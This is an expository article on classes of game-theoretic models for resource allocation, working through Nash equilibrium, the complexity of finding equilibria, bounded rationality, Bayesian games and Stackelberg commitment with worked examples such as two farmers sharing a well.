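# Classes of game-theoretic models and the resource-allocation problems they fit: Stackelberg, congestion, potential, coalitional, matching and evolutionary games

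## What a game model specifies

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other decision-makers choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the field its first full treatment in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Economists, engineers, biologists and computer scientists now use it, often for problems involving scarce resources. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe how game theorists came to advise on the design of auctions and of the clearinghouse that assigns medical graduates to American hospitals.

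Allocating a resource becomes a strategic problem when one agent's use changes what the resource is worth to others. For example, a driver who joins a busy road slows everyone behind, and a phone that transmits on a crowded radio channel interferes with nearby phones. Without such effects, each user faces an ordinary optimisation problem for which game theory is of little use.

The simplest game model specifies the players, the strategies open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of strategies.

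### Two farmers and one well

Suppose two farmers, Ana and Ben, draw on the same well. At the start of the season, each sets a pump to run lightly or heavily without knowing the other's choice. The table gives invented profits in thousands of dollars, with Ana's first in each cell.

| | Ben pumps lightly | Ben pumps heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana pumps lightly** | 6, 6 | 3, 8 |
| **Ana pumps heavily** | 8, 3 | 1, 1 |

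If both farmers pump lightly, there is enough water for each to have a decent harvest. If only one pumps heavily, that farmer does even better and the neighbour does worse. If both pump heavily, the well runs dry in midsummer.

Ana and Ben are the players. A player is any decision-maker, whether a person, a firm, a device or a program. A strategy is a player's full plan of action. Here it is a single pump setting, but in a game with several moves it has to cover every situation in which the player might need to act. The numbers in the cells are payoffs, which measure how much a player values each outcome. A cost counts as a negative payoff.

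A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff given what the others do. If Ben pumps lightly, Ana's best response is to pump heavily, which gives her 8 instead of 6. If Ben pumps heavily, her best response is to pump lightly and get 3, because pumping heavily too would help drain the well and give her only 1. The same is true for Ben with the names swapped.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. The well game has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes. In one, Ana pumps heavily and Ben pumps lightly, and in the other they switch. Holt and Roth suggest checking for an equilibrium with an "announcement test". The strategies pass if no player would want to reconsider after everyone announced theirs at the same moment.

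In both of those equilibria the farmers use pure strategies, meaning that each picks one action for certain. A player who randomises uses a mixed strategy. Suppose each farmer tosses a fair coin to choose the setting. Ana then expects ½ × 6 + ½ × 3 = 4.5 from light pumping and ½ × 8 + ½ × 1 = 4.5 from heavy pumping. She cannot raise her payoff by changing her strategy, and neither can Ben, so the two coin tosses form a third equilibrium. Newcomers often find such an equilibrium odd because Ana gains nothing by choosing these probabilities over any others. Her probabilities matter because they keep Ben indifferent between his two settings, and he is willing to toss a coin only if he is indifferent.

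Whether an outcome is an equilibrium and whether it is a good outcome are separate matters. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. Social welfare is the sum of all players' payoffs. Light pumping by both farmers yields a total of 12, the highest in the table, but it is not an equilibrium, because either farmer could gain 2 by switching to heavy. The two pure equilibria yield 11. They are Pareto efficient all the same, since any move away from them costs the heavy pumper something. The coin-toss equilibrium does badly by either measure: it yields 9 on average, and both farmers would rather have a sure 6 than an expected 4.5. (Adding up payoffs makes sense only if a unit of payoff means the same thing for everyone. Dollars make that easy to assume. Pareto efficiency needs no such assumption.)

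The farmers' problem gets worse if a light pumper who faces a heavy pumper earns 0 instead of 3. Heavy pumping is then each farmer's best response whatever the other does, and in the only equilibrium each earns 1, though each could earn 6 if both pumped lightly. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Holt and Roth trace to an experiment that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran at the Rand Corporation in January 1950. Players in that experiment, and in many later ones, often managed some cooperation anyway. Equilibrium can therefore be a poor forecast of behaviour but still show where incentives will make cooperation hard to sustain.

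### Why equilibria exist and why they can be hard to find

*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proved that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies, has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gives a proof that is easier to picture. It defines a map that shifts each player's probabilities towards the pure strategies that would give that player a higher payoff than their current mix. The map is continuous and takes the space of mixed strategies to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one point unchanged. At that point, no pure strategy would give any player a higher payoff than their current mix, so the point is an equilibrium.

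The argument proves that the point exists but gives no fast way to find it. Finding an equilibrium of a general game is PPAD-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which no fast general method is known.

Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, explains PPAD through a puzzle about finding a dead end in a vast maze of one-way corridors. Every room has at most one entrance and at most one exit, and you start in a room with an exit and no entrance. You can never return to a room you have visited, because that room would need another entrance, and the number of rooms is finite, so you must eventually reach a dead end. But a short description can define a maze with more rooms than anyone could walk through in the lifetime of the universe. PPAD is the class of search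 problems that a computer can quickly translate into this puzzle. Finding equilibria is PPAD-complete, which means that the translation also works in the other direction: for any such maze, one can write down a game whose equilibria reveal a dead end. A fast method for finding equilibria would therefore solve every problem in the class quickly. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved completeness for games with four players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved it for two. The class also contains problems that matter for dividing resources. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, lists the search for market equilibria and for divisions of a cake that leave nobody envious.

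Nobody has proved that these problems have no fast algorithm (one whose running time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the game). But Conitzer (2016) remarks in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that computer scientists generally stop looking for one once they have a result of this type. The evidence of difficulty is stronger when a modeller wants a good equilibrium and not just any equilibrium, because deciding whether a two-player game has an equilibrium whose total payoff exceeds a given threshold is NP-complete.

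Even approximate equilibria can be hard to find. Suppose all payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a set of strategies is acceptable if no player could gain more than some tolerance ε by changing strategy alone. Every set of strategies meets a tolerance of 1. For two players, the best known polynomial-time method achieves a tolerance of about 0.31, according to Deng, Li and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, shows that if the end-of-line puzzle takes exponential time, then for every fixed tolerance below 1 there is some number of players at which no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can always find an acceptable set of strategies.

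Economists have often defended equilibrium models by arguing that real players do not compute equilibria but eventually reach them by trial and error. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) addresses this defence. It reports that, after more than seventy years of proposals, no known adjustment rule is both efficient to compute at each step and guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in every game from every starting point. The paper conjectures that such a rule can exist only if PPAD problems are easy to solve.

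All of this concerns the worst case as games grow large; the well game takes a minute to solve by hand. Special structure can also make large games tractable, which is one practical reason to sort games into classes before trying to solve them. For example, in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time.

### The game and the rule for solving it

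A game describes a situation, and a solution concept is a rule for selecting which of the game's outcomes count as solutions. One such rule, Nash equilibrium, gives three outcomes in the original well game. Under maximin, a more cautious rule, each player chooses the strategy with the best worst case. Light pumping guarantees a farmer 3 and heavy pumping guarantees only 1, so two cautious farmers both pump lightly and earn 6 each. Maximin therefore gives a different answer from the same table of payoffs. A claim about what a model predicts is incomplete until the modeller has named both the game and the solution concept.

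The boundary between the game and the solution concept is not fixed. In Conitzer's example, a player commits to a mixed strategy before the other player acts. One can keep the original payoff table and treat the best such commitment as a new solution concept, or write out a longer game in which the commitment is the first move and apply a familiar equilibrium concept. Both treatments are correct, but the longer game has infinitely many possible first moves, and Conitzer shows that the payoff table is a much better starting point for computation.

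### Five questions that separate the classes

Two allocation problems with identical payoffs can need different models. The choice of model also depends on five other things: how well the players reason, what they know, who moves first and whether the others see that move, whether anyone can enforce agreements, and who interacts with whom.

**How well do the players reason?** The most demanding interpretation of Nash equilibrium assumes that each player works out everyone's best responses and expects the others to do the same. Holt and Roth describe a much weaker interpretation, in which players gradually shift towards strategies that have earned higher payoffs, and an equilibrium is a point where this adjustment can stop. Models that allow for errors or for only a few steps of reasoning fall between these two.

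**What do the players know?** Information is complete if everyone knows the players, strategies and payoffs, and knows that everyone else knows them. It is perfect if each player who moves has seen all earlier moves. Chess has both complete and perfect information. The well game has complete but imperfect information, because the farmers know the whole payoff table but choose their settings without seeing each other's. The three-player poker game in Nash's 1951 paper is also complete but imperfect, because the players know the deck, the stakes and the rules, but not which cards the others were dealt. Open haggling over the price of water has perfect but incomplete information, because each side hears every offer but doesn't know what the water is worth to the other. A sealed-bid auction usually has neither, because bidders don't know their rivals' bids or how much their rivals value the item.

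**Who moves first, and is the move seen?** Suppose that Ana bolts her pump to the heavy setting while Ben watches. His best response is now to pump lightly, so the only sensible prediction is 8 for Ana and 3 for Ben. Moving first is not enough to produce this result. If Ben cannot see the pump, he is in the same position as before. If Ana can quietly unbolt it later, he has no reason to take the setting as final.

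**Can anyone enforce agreements?** Both farmers would prefer a pact to pump lightly over the coin-toss equilibrium, but each would gain by breaking the pact. In a non-cooperative model, nothing outside the game enforces agreements, so only those that are themselves equilibria survive. In a cooperative model, players can form coalitions and an outside party enforces what they agree. Nash imagined an umpire in this role, and Holt and Roth mention the courts. The names mislead many readers, because players in a cooperative model may be entirely selfish and players in a non-cooperative one may end up helping each other. If Ana and Ben can sign a binding contract, the interesting question becomes how to share the 12 they can earn together, rather than how hard each will pump. Nash also proposed connecting the two kinds of model by writing the negotiation into the game as a series of moves. This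 works when the modeller knows how the bargaining proceeds. Often the modeller does not, and a cooperative model is then more practical.

**Who interacts with whom?** The players may be individuals acting alone or groups acting as a unit. They may be on two sides of a market, like hospitals and medical graduates, where each side cares whom it is matched with. They may also form a large population whose members meet at random. Holt and Roth point out that in a population, the coin-toss equilibrium can also mean that half the farmers pump heavily and half lightly, without any of them tossing a coin.

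### The six classes

Six classes of model cover much of the work on resource allocation. Some are defined by the answers to these questions, while congestion and potential games are defined by the form of their payoffs.

- In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and one or more followers observe it before they choose.
- In a congestion game, each player picks resources, such as roads or servers, whose cost depends only on how many players use them.
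- In a potential game, one function of everybody's strategies tracks the gain or loss of any player who switches alone.
- In a coalitional game, the modeller starts from the total payoff that each possible group could secure and looks for an acceptable way to divide it.
- In a matching game, agents on two sides, such as students and schools, have preferences over one another, and the outcome is a pairing.
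- In an evolutionary game, members of a population follow fixed strategies, and strategies that earn more than the average become more common.

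## What players are assumed to know and how well they reason

Four of the six classes use Nash equilibrium or a close relative of it as their solution concept. Ana and Ben set their pumps without seeing each other's choice, so to reach an equilibrium, each has to predict correctly what the other will do. Perhaps they can work it out by reasoning, or farmers in their position have learned it over many past seasons. These two explanations require very different things of the players.

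### Reasoning towards equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, begin by observing that if every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, the choices form a Nash equilibrium. Here, a rational player maximises expected payoff given their beliefs, and knowing something means giving it probability 1. The observation is true almost by definition, and it does not explain how Ana could know Ben's setting in advance.

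Aumann and Brandenburger's main results assume that players know each other's beliefs rather than each other's choices. Ben picks one definite setting rather than randomizing, and a mixed strategy for Ben describes Ana's belief about his choice, which they call a conjecture. With two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures.

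To prove this, suppose Ben thinks that Ana may pump heavily. He knows that she is rational, what her payoffs are and what she expects of him, so heavy pumping must be a best response to her expectation. The same holds for every other setting he thinks possible for her, and for every setting she thinks possible for him. Each conjecture therefore gives weight only to best responses to the other, as a mixed-strategy equilibrium requires.

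Mutual knowledge is enough for this argument, which means that each player knows the facts but may not know that the other knows them. Common knowledge is a much stronger condition, in which everyone knows the facts, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Many theorists, including Aumann and Brandenburger by their own admission, had written as if equilibrium depended on common knowledge.

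The conditions are stricter for three or more players. As before, the players must know the payoffs and one another's rationality. They must also have a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differ only because their information differs, and their conjectures must now be common knowledge. One reason is that Ana and Ben might otherwise hold different beliefs about a third farmer, leaving no single mixed strategy to assign to her.

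Players can agree on how likely each individual player's choices are and still not play an equilibrium. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, two players each choose heads or tails, and everyone thinks each of them is equally likely to choose either. A third player can take a guaranteed 2 or bet that the other two will match, which pays 3 if they do and nothing if they don't. If the two choices were independent, the bet would be worth 1.5 on average, so the third player takes the 2 in the game's only equilibrium. But this player has private information that makes a match three times as likely as a mismatch, so the bet is worth 2.25 and a rational player takes it. All three players are rational and know one another's conjectures, but the conjectures are not common knowledge, and the result is not an equilibrium.

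These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by accident. Later authors reached the same conclusions from somewhat weaker common-knowledge assumptions, according to *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023). Knowledge of other players' conjectures is probably the hardest condition to meet in practice. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows what the salesman expects of her because she has seen his statistics on how customers bargain. Such knowledge is plausible in a settled market, but less so among strangers who compete for a resource once.

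*Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games* (Ismail, 2022) shows that in some games it is logically impossible for all players to know both that everyone is rational and that everyone's beliefs will prove correct. The two assumptions are always compatible in two-player zero-sum games. For those games, *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) derives equilibrium from individual rationality and a shared understanding that plausible actions stay plausible after players discard the implausible ones. But few allocation problems are zero-sum, because congestion, waste and idle capacity change the total the players receive.

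### What common knowledge of rationality rules out

If the farmers have common knowledge of the payoffs and of each other's rationality, but do not know each other's conjectures, the appropriate solution concept is rationalizability, which Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced independently in 1984. To find the rationalizable strategies, an analyst deletes every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about what the other players will do. The analyst then repeats the test, allowing only beliefs about the strategies that remain, until no more can be deleted.

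In the original well game, neither setting can be eliminated, because pumping heavily is the best response to pumping lightly, and vice versa. Ana may pump heavily because she expects Ben to pump lightly, and she may expect this because she thinks he expects her to pump heavily. Ben can reason the same way about Ana. Both then pump heavily and the well runs dry, although neither has made a logical error. Each was wrongly certain that the other would pump lightly, and further reasoning would not have corrected that belief.

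*Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016) restates Robert Aumann's theorem that a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it fits a model with two features. Rationality is common knowledge, and all players start from the same prior, which matches those strategies. Rationalizability assumes common knowledge of rationality without the shared prior. It gives a precise prediction only in games such as the prisoner's dilemma version of the well game, where light pumping is never a best response and is eliminated immediately.

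### Learning from experience

Nash also proposed what he called the "mass action" interpretation of equilibrium, which requires very little reasoning. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, trace it to the final pages of his 1950 doctoral thesis and note that it appears in none of his other publications.

In a hypothetical example, one farmer from an upstream population and one from a downstream population are paired at random at a shared well each season. The farmers need not know the payoff table or think about their neighbours' reasoning. They only gather evidence about each pump setting's average payoff. If 70 per cent of downstream farmers pump lightly, upstream farmers average 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.1 from light pumping and 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9 from heavy pumping. As upstream farmers learn this, those who pump lightly switch to heavy pumping.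 In a steady state, every setting still in use must be a best response to the mix in the other population, so the two mixes form a Nash equilibrium.

The argument assumes that the mixes are steady but does not prove that they will become steady. Biggar and colleagues report that nobody has found an efficient adjustment rule that settles in every game. (Replicator dynamics, a well-known rule for how such populations change, belongs to evolutionary game theory.) Nash expected only an approximate equilibrium, because people's information and their use of it are imperfect. This interpretation suits recurring problems with many participants, such as commuting, but gives little support for predicting that a one-off spectrum auction will reach equilibrium.

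### Two models of imperfect reasoning

Logit choice lets players make mistakes but makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. If action a has expected payoff U(a), the player chooses it with probability

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b)),

where the sum runs over all the player's actions b. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, describe β as the player's level of rationality. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit it approaches an exact best response. If Ana is sure that Ben will pump lightly, she compares 6 with 8. At β = 1 she pumps heavily with probability 0.88, and at β = 3 with probability above 0.99.

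In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, every player follows this rule. Each player's payoffs U are averages weighted by the other players' actual choice probabilities. In equilibrium, putting these payoffs into the formula gives back the same probabilities for every player.

Take the prisoner's dilemma version of the well game, and let q be the probability that a farmer pumps heavily. Heavy pumping earns 2 more than light pumping against a light pumper and 1 more against a heavy pumper, so its average advantage is 2 − q. The equilibrium condition is

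q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2 − q))).

At β = 1 the solution is q ≈ 0.77, so each farmer pumps lightly about 23 per cent of the time. At β = 3 this falls to about 4 per cent. The model therefore allows for some of the cooperation that experimenters observe and Nash equilibrium rules out, but only as error. In the original well game, the coin-toss equilibrium exists at every β, but equilibria in which one farmer is more likely than the other to pump heavily appear only when β exceeds 1, because farmers who choose more noisily cannot sustain separate roles.

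β has to be estimated from data, and its value depends on the units of payoff. A modeller who restates the farmers' profits in dollars instead of thousands of dollars must divide β by 1,000 to keep the same predictions. An estimate from one setting may therefore be a poor guide to another.

Level-k reasoning puts the mistake elsewhere. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose imperfectly but have correct beliefs about how often the others choose each action. In a level-k model, they choose exact best responses to beliefs that may be wrong. A level-0 player picks at random or picks some obvious option. A player at a higher level assumes that everyone else is exactly one level lower:

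s(k) = a best response to s(k − 1).

The predictions depend on the modeller's choice of level-0 behaviour and on how many players there are at each level.

### The guessing game

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, tested how many steps of reasoning people take. In groups of 15 to 18, each person chose a number from 0 to 100. The person closest to p times the average, where everyone knew the multiplier p, won 20 Deutschmarks, about $13 at the time. People who tied split the prize. Each group played four rounds and saw all the chosen numbers after each one.

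Suppose p is 2/3. The target cannot exceed 66.7, so a guess above 66.7 never does better than 66.7 and sometimes does worse. If everyone discards those guesses, the target cannot exceed 44.4, and so on down to 0. When p is below 1, everyone guessing 0 is the only Nash equilibrium. (This elimination is slightly stricter than rationalizability, which does not rule out a guess merely because another always does at least as well.) A level-k player instead starts from 50, the average of random guesses, and chooses 50 × pᵏ, which is about 33 for level 1, 22 for level 2 and 15 for level 3.

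| p | Players | Average guess, round 1 | Equilibrium guess | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 48 | 27.05 | 0 | More than half of guesses below 1 |
| 2/3 | 67 | 36.73 | 0 | Group medians from 3 to 10 |
| 4/3 | 51 | 60.12 | 0 or 100 | 68 per cent chose 100 |

Nobody chose the equilibrium guess of 0 in the first round when p was 1/2 or 2/3. Almost half of those players guessed close to the level-1 or level-2 number, and across the whole experiment only 6 to 10 per cent of players reached level 3 or beyond. Guessing 0 would have been a poor choice, because the best first-round guess was about 25 when p was 2/3 and about 13.5 when p was 1/2. Both are close to the level-2 number.

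Guesses moved towards equilibrium in later rounds, but Nagel found no sign that most players were reasoning more deeply. The most common depth of reasoning, measured from the previous round's average, stayed at two steps. A simpler rule described the changes better. Players who had guessed too high relative to the previous average cut their next guess more sharply, and those who had guessed too low cut it less. About 73 per cent of the changes fitted this rule.

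The evidence for distinct levels comes mainly from the first round, since guesses stopped clustering around the level-k numbers after that. The experiment therefore supports using level-k to model how people play a game for the first time and a learning model for later rounds. For resource allocation, this suggests that equilibrium may predict behavior much better once people have used a system many times than when it is new.

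### Players who do not know each other's payoffs

The models so far assume that every player knows all the payoffs. Users of a shared resource often know their own demand but not anyone else's. John Harsanyi showed in 1967–68 how to model such cases. Each player has a type, which represents their private information, including their payoffs and their beliefs about the other players' types. In the standard version, chance draws the types from a distribution that everyone knows, and each player learns only their own. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the result as a game that opens with a move by chance. Incomplete information about payoffs thus becomes imperfect information about an earlier move, which ordinary game theory can handle.

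A strategy is now a rule that gives an action for each type. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the action for each type maximises expected payoff given the other players' rules. Formally, player i of type tᵢ chooses the action a that maximises

Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) × uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), tᵢ),

where t₋ᵢ stands for the other players' types, s₋ᵢ for their rules, and p for the probability that player i gives to those types.

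Suppose two users share one radio channel, and each must transmit or wait. Transmitting alone is worth 8 to a user with heavy demand and 2 to a user with light demand. If both transmit, their signals collide and each loses 4. Waiting is worth 0. Each user has heavy demand with probability ½, independently of the other, and knows only its own demand.

Let x be the probability that the other user transmits. Transmitting then gives a heavy user 8(1 − x) − 4x = 8 − 12x and a light user 2(1 − x) − 4x = 2 − 6x. A heavy user should transmit if x is below 2/3, and a light user only if x is below 1/3. If heavy users transmit and light users wait, x is ½. A heavy user then expects 2 from transmitting and a light user expects −1, so neither gains by switching, and the rule "transmit if demand is heavy" is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

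The equilibrium wastes much of the channel. A quarter of the time both users are heavy and collide, and another quarter of the time both are light and leave the channel idle. The users' combined payoff averages 2. A planner who knew both demands and always picked the better user would raise that average to 6.5.

The distribution of types also affects behaviour. If only one user in five has heavy demand, light users can no longer all wait in equilibrium, because the channel would be free so often that each would do better by transmitting. In the symmetric equilibrium, they transmit one time in six, which raises x to 1/3 and makes them indifferent between transmitting and waiting.

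The original example has another equilibrium, in which one user always transmits and the other always waits. It yields 5 on average, but two identical users who cannot communicate cannot easily settle who should wait. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, studied this kind of difficulty in language models, though with payoffs that both sides knew. They ran about 53,000 one-shot games between copies of the same model, using 13 models and allowing no communication. Each copy knew that its counterparts were running the same model. On their scale, 0 is the joint payoff of the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, 1 is the best possible joint payoff and −1 the worst. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 0 in nearly all the two-player games. Several smaller models also scored above 0 when both players gained by choosing the same action, but below −0.5 when the players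 needed to choose different actions. In team games with three actions, most models scored below 0. Gemini and GPT-5.6 were left out of the team games because of the cost.

### Asking users what they need

A controller could try to avoid collisions by asking the users about their demand. Suppose it gives the channel to whoever reports heavier demand and tosses a coin if the reports are equal. If the other user is honest, a light user expects a payoff of 0.5 from reporting honestly and 1.5 from claiming heavy demand, so users would soon report only heavy demand.

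*A Resource Allocation Game and its Equilibrium Strategies* (Lee, 2026) analyses a rule with the opposite effect. A controller with c units of a resource serves the smallest request first and grants each request in full or not at all. Each user knows its own demand and the distribution of the others' demands. It gains nothing from units beyond its demand and incurs a cost that rises with the size of its request.

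With two users, a request for up to half of the resource always succeeds, because a rival with a smaller request leaves enough behind. A larger request may fail. Suppose there are 10 units, and a request for 7 succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If the cost of asking is negligible, a user who needs 7 does better to ask for 5, which it is certain to get, than to ask for 7, which yields 4.2 on average.

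Lee finds equilibria in which users request their full demand up to some point and then cap the request. In one numerical example with two users, both cap their requests at about 1.17 units. The user who tends to have lighter demand never asks for more. The other goes back to requesting its full demand once that demand passes about 1.23, then caps again at about 1.44. A request just above 1.17 falls behind all of the rival's capped requests, which sharply reduces its chance of success. Asking for still more lowers its priority only slightly further, so a large enough request makes up for the lower chance. For large groups, Lee approximates the total of the other users' requests with a normal distribution and gives an algorithm that finds an equilibrium of the approximate game in finitely many steps.

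A controller that treats these requests as measurements of demand will underestimate how much its users need. It can correct for this only if it models how they choose their requests.

### Which assumptions belong to a class

Most assumptions about reasoning and information are not tied to one class of game, but some are. A Stackelberg follower must observe the leader's commitment. Players in an evolutionary game do not reason about their strategies, although the same payoff table can also describe a game between players who reason carefully. The assumption in coalitional games that agreements are binding concerns enforcement rather than reasoning.

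Lee writes that Stackelberg and coalitional games need complete information. This is true of the basic versions, but modellers can relax the assumption. In a Stackelberg game, for example, the leader may not know the follower's type. Researchers who study security patrols often use versions of logit choice to model human attackers as followers. Wang and colleagues apply the logit formula to a potential game through log-linear learning, in which players revise their actions one at a time in response to their neighbours' latest actions.

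*A Two-Player Resource-Sharing Game with Asymmetric Information* (Wijewardena and Neely, 2023) adds private information to a congestion game. Two users each choose one of several channels and split its value equally if they choose the same one. Each user can measure the value of some channels but knows only the distribution for the rest. This changes how a user should value a channel that only the rival can measure. Suppose such a channel is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, and the rival chooses it only when it is worth 10. Choosing it then yields 2.5 on average, because the user must split the 10 whenever the channel is worth anything. A user who treated the rival's choice as independent of the channel's value would overestimate this as 3.75.

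Wijewardena and Neely use ideas from potential games to show that the two users can still get as close as they like to an equilibrium by taking turns to choose best responses. For users who do not trust each other enough to assume anything about the rival's aims, they drop equilibrium and maximise the worst-case expected payoff. If neither user can measure any channel, the worst-case strategy randomises among the channels with the highest average values, giving lower probabilities to the better ones among them.

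## Stackelberg games: one player commits first

When Ana bolts her pump to the heavy setting while Ben watches, she becomes the leader in a Stackelberg game and he becomes the follower. Her move is a commitment because he can see it and she cannot take it back.

The usual way to solve such a game is backward induction. The analyst first works out the follower's best response to every move by the leader, then picks the leader's best move given those responses. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg studied the problem in 1934 for two firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus the firms' total output. If the leader produces q, the follower does best by producing (12 − q)/2, which makes the price (12 − q)/2 as well. The leader therefore earns q(12 − q)/2, which is highest at q = 6. The follower produces 3, and the profits are 18 and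 9. If the firms chose at the same time, each would produce 4 in equilibrium and earn 16, so the leader gains by claiming a large share of the market first.

### Committing to an action and committing to a mixture

Conitzer uses a small game to show how much a leader can gain. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
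| **Leader plays Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and plays Left, so each player gets 1. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

Now suppose the leader can commit to Down. The follower's best response is Right, and the leader gets 2. Merely announcing Down would not be enough, because the leader would still gain 1 by switching to Up at the last moment.

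The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. If the leader plays Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51, the follower expects 0.49 from Left and 0.51 from Right, and so plays Right. The leader's expected payoff is then 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the two probabilities move closer to one half, the leader's payoff approaches 2.5.

Committing to a mixture is different from choosing a commitment at random. Suppose the leader tosses a coin, commits to whichever action comes up, and shows it to the follower. The follower plays Left after Up and Right after Down, so the leader averages 1.5. No randomisation of this kind can yield more than 2, the payoff from the best single action. The mixture yields more because the follower knows the probabilities but must act before seeing the result. A police force can commit to a mixture by letting a computer draw each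 day's patrol from fixed odds. Observers can learn the odds over time without knowing where the officers will be tomorrow.

### Computing the best commitment

The standard method for finding the best mixture, which Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2006, computes, for each of the follower's actions, the most the leader can earn while keeping that action a best response. Checking a grid of possible mixtures quickly becomes impractical, since 20 actions with probabilities in steps of one tenth already give about 20 million mixtures.

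For a follower action j, let p(i) be the probability that the leader plays action i, and let L and F be the leader's and follower's payoffs. The task is to choose the probabilities that maximise

Σ p(i) × L(i, j)

subject to

Σ p(i) × [F(i, j) − F(i, k)] ≥ 0 for every other follower action k.

The constraints ensure that the follower cannot do better than j, and that the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. The objective and constraints are linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear program. The analyst solves one program for each follower action and keeps the solution that is best for the leader. A program has no solution if no mixture makes its action a best response, but at least one program always has a solution.

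In Conitzer's game, let p be the probability that the leader plays Up. Left is a best response when p is at least ½, and the leader then earns p, which is at most 1. Right is a best response when p is at most ½, and the leader then earns 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, which is at most 2.5. The second program has the higher maximum, so the leader commits to p = ½.

The method runs in polynomial time because it solves one linear program for each of the follower's actions, each program is about as large as the payoff table, and linear programs take polynomial time to solve. Finding the best commitment in a two-player game is therefore easier, as far as anyone knows, than finding a Nash equilibrium of the same game.

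This advantage disappears if the leader does not know which of several types the follower is. The leader must then choose one mixture to play against all the types, each of which may respond differently. The method would need a separate linear program for every combination of responses. If the follower has 10 actions and 6 possible types, there are a million programs, and each further type multiplies the number by 10. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Practical systems use mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. These can take exponential time to solve in the worst case but are often fast enough in practice.

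### Who gains from commitment

Committing to a single action can be a mistake. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who visibly commits to rock will lose. But *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, by von Stengel and Zamir (2010), shows that the option of committing to a mixture of actions never leaves the leader worse off than in a Nash equilibrium.

To see why, take any equilibrium and let the leader commit to the strategy used there. Every action the follower might have played in that equilibrium is still a best response. At least one of those actions gives the leader no less than the equilibrium average, so a follower who breaks ties in the leader's favour leaves the leader at least as well off as before. The leader may then find an even better commitment. (If ties can go either way, the leader's possible payoffs form a range, and von Stengel and Zamir prove that this range still compares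 favourably with the range of Nash payoffs.)

The same holds for correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the advice. Conitzer explains why using a linear program that finds the leader's best correlated equilibrium, with constraints ensuring that both players are willing to follow their advice. Removing the leader's constraints gives a program for the best commitment, and removing constraints can never lower the maximum.

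In two-player zero-sum games, commitment neither helps nor hurts. The leader's best mixture is the maximin strategy, which is also the equilibrium strategy.

Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, study the commitment value, which is the highest payoff a leader can secure, or get arbitrarily close to, by committing. They prove that, except in games with coincidental ties, an optimal commitment that is pure always forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's response. Otherwise, the leader would have a better action against that response, and could earn more by shifting a little probability to it without changing the follower's choice. So if a leader's best commitment earns more than every Nash equilibrium, it must be mixed. In Conitzer's game, committing to Down earns more than the equilibrium, which is consistent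 with this result because Down is not the best commitment.

The leader's commitment may hurt the follower. In that game the follower gets 1 in equilibrium and 1 when the leader commits to Down, but only 0.5 when the leader commits to playing Up half the time. The payoffs total 3 whenever the follower plays Right, so the extra 0.5 that the leader gains by mixing rather than always playing Down comes entirely from the follower.

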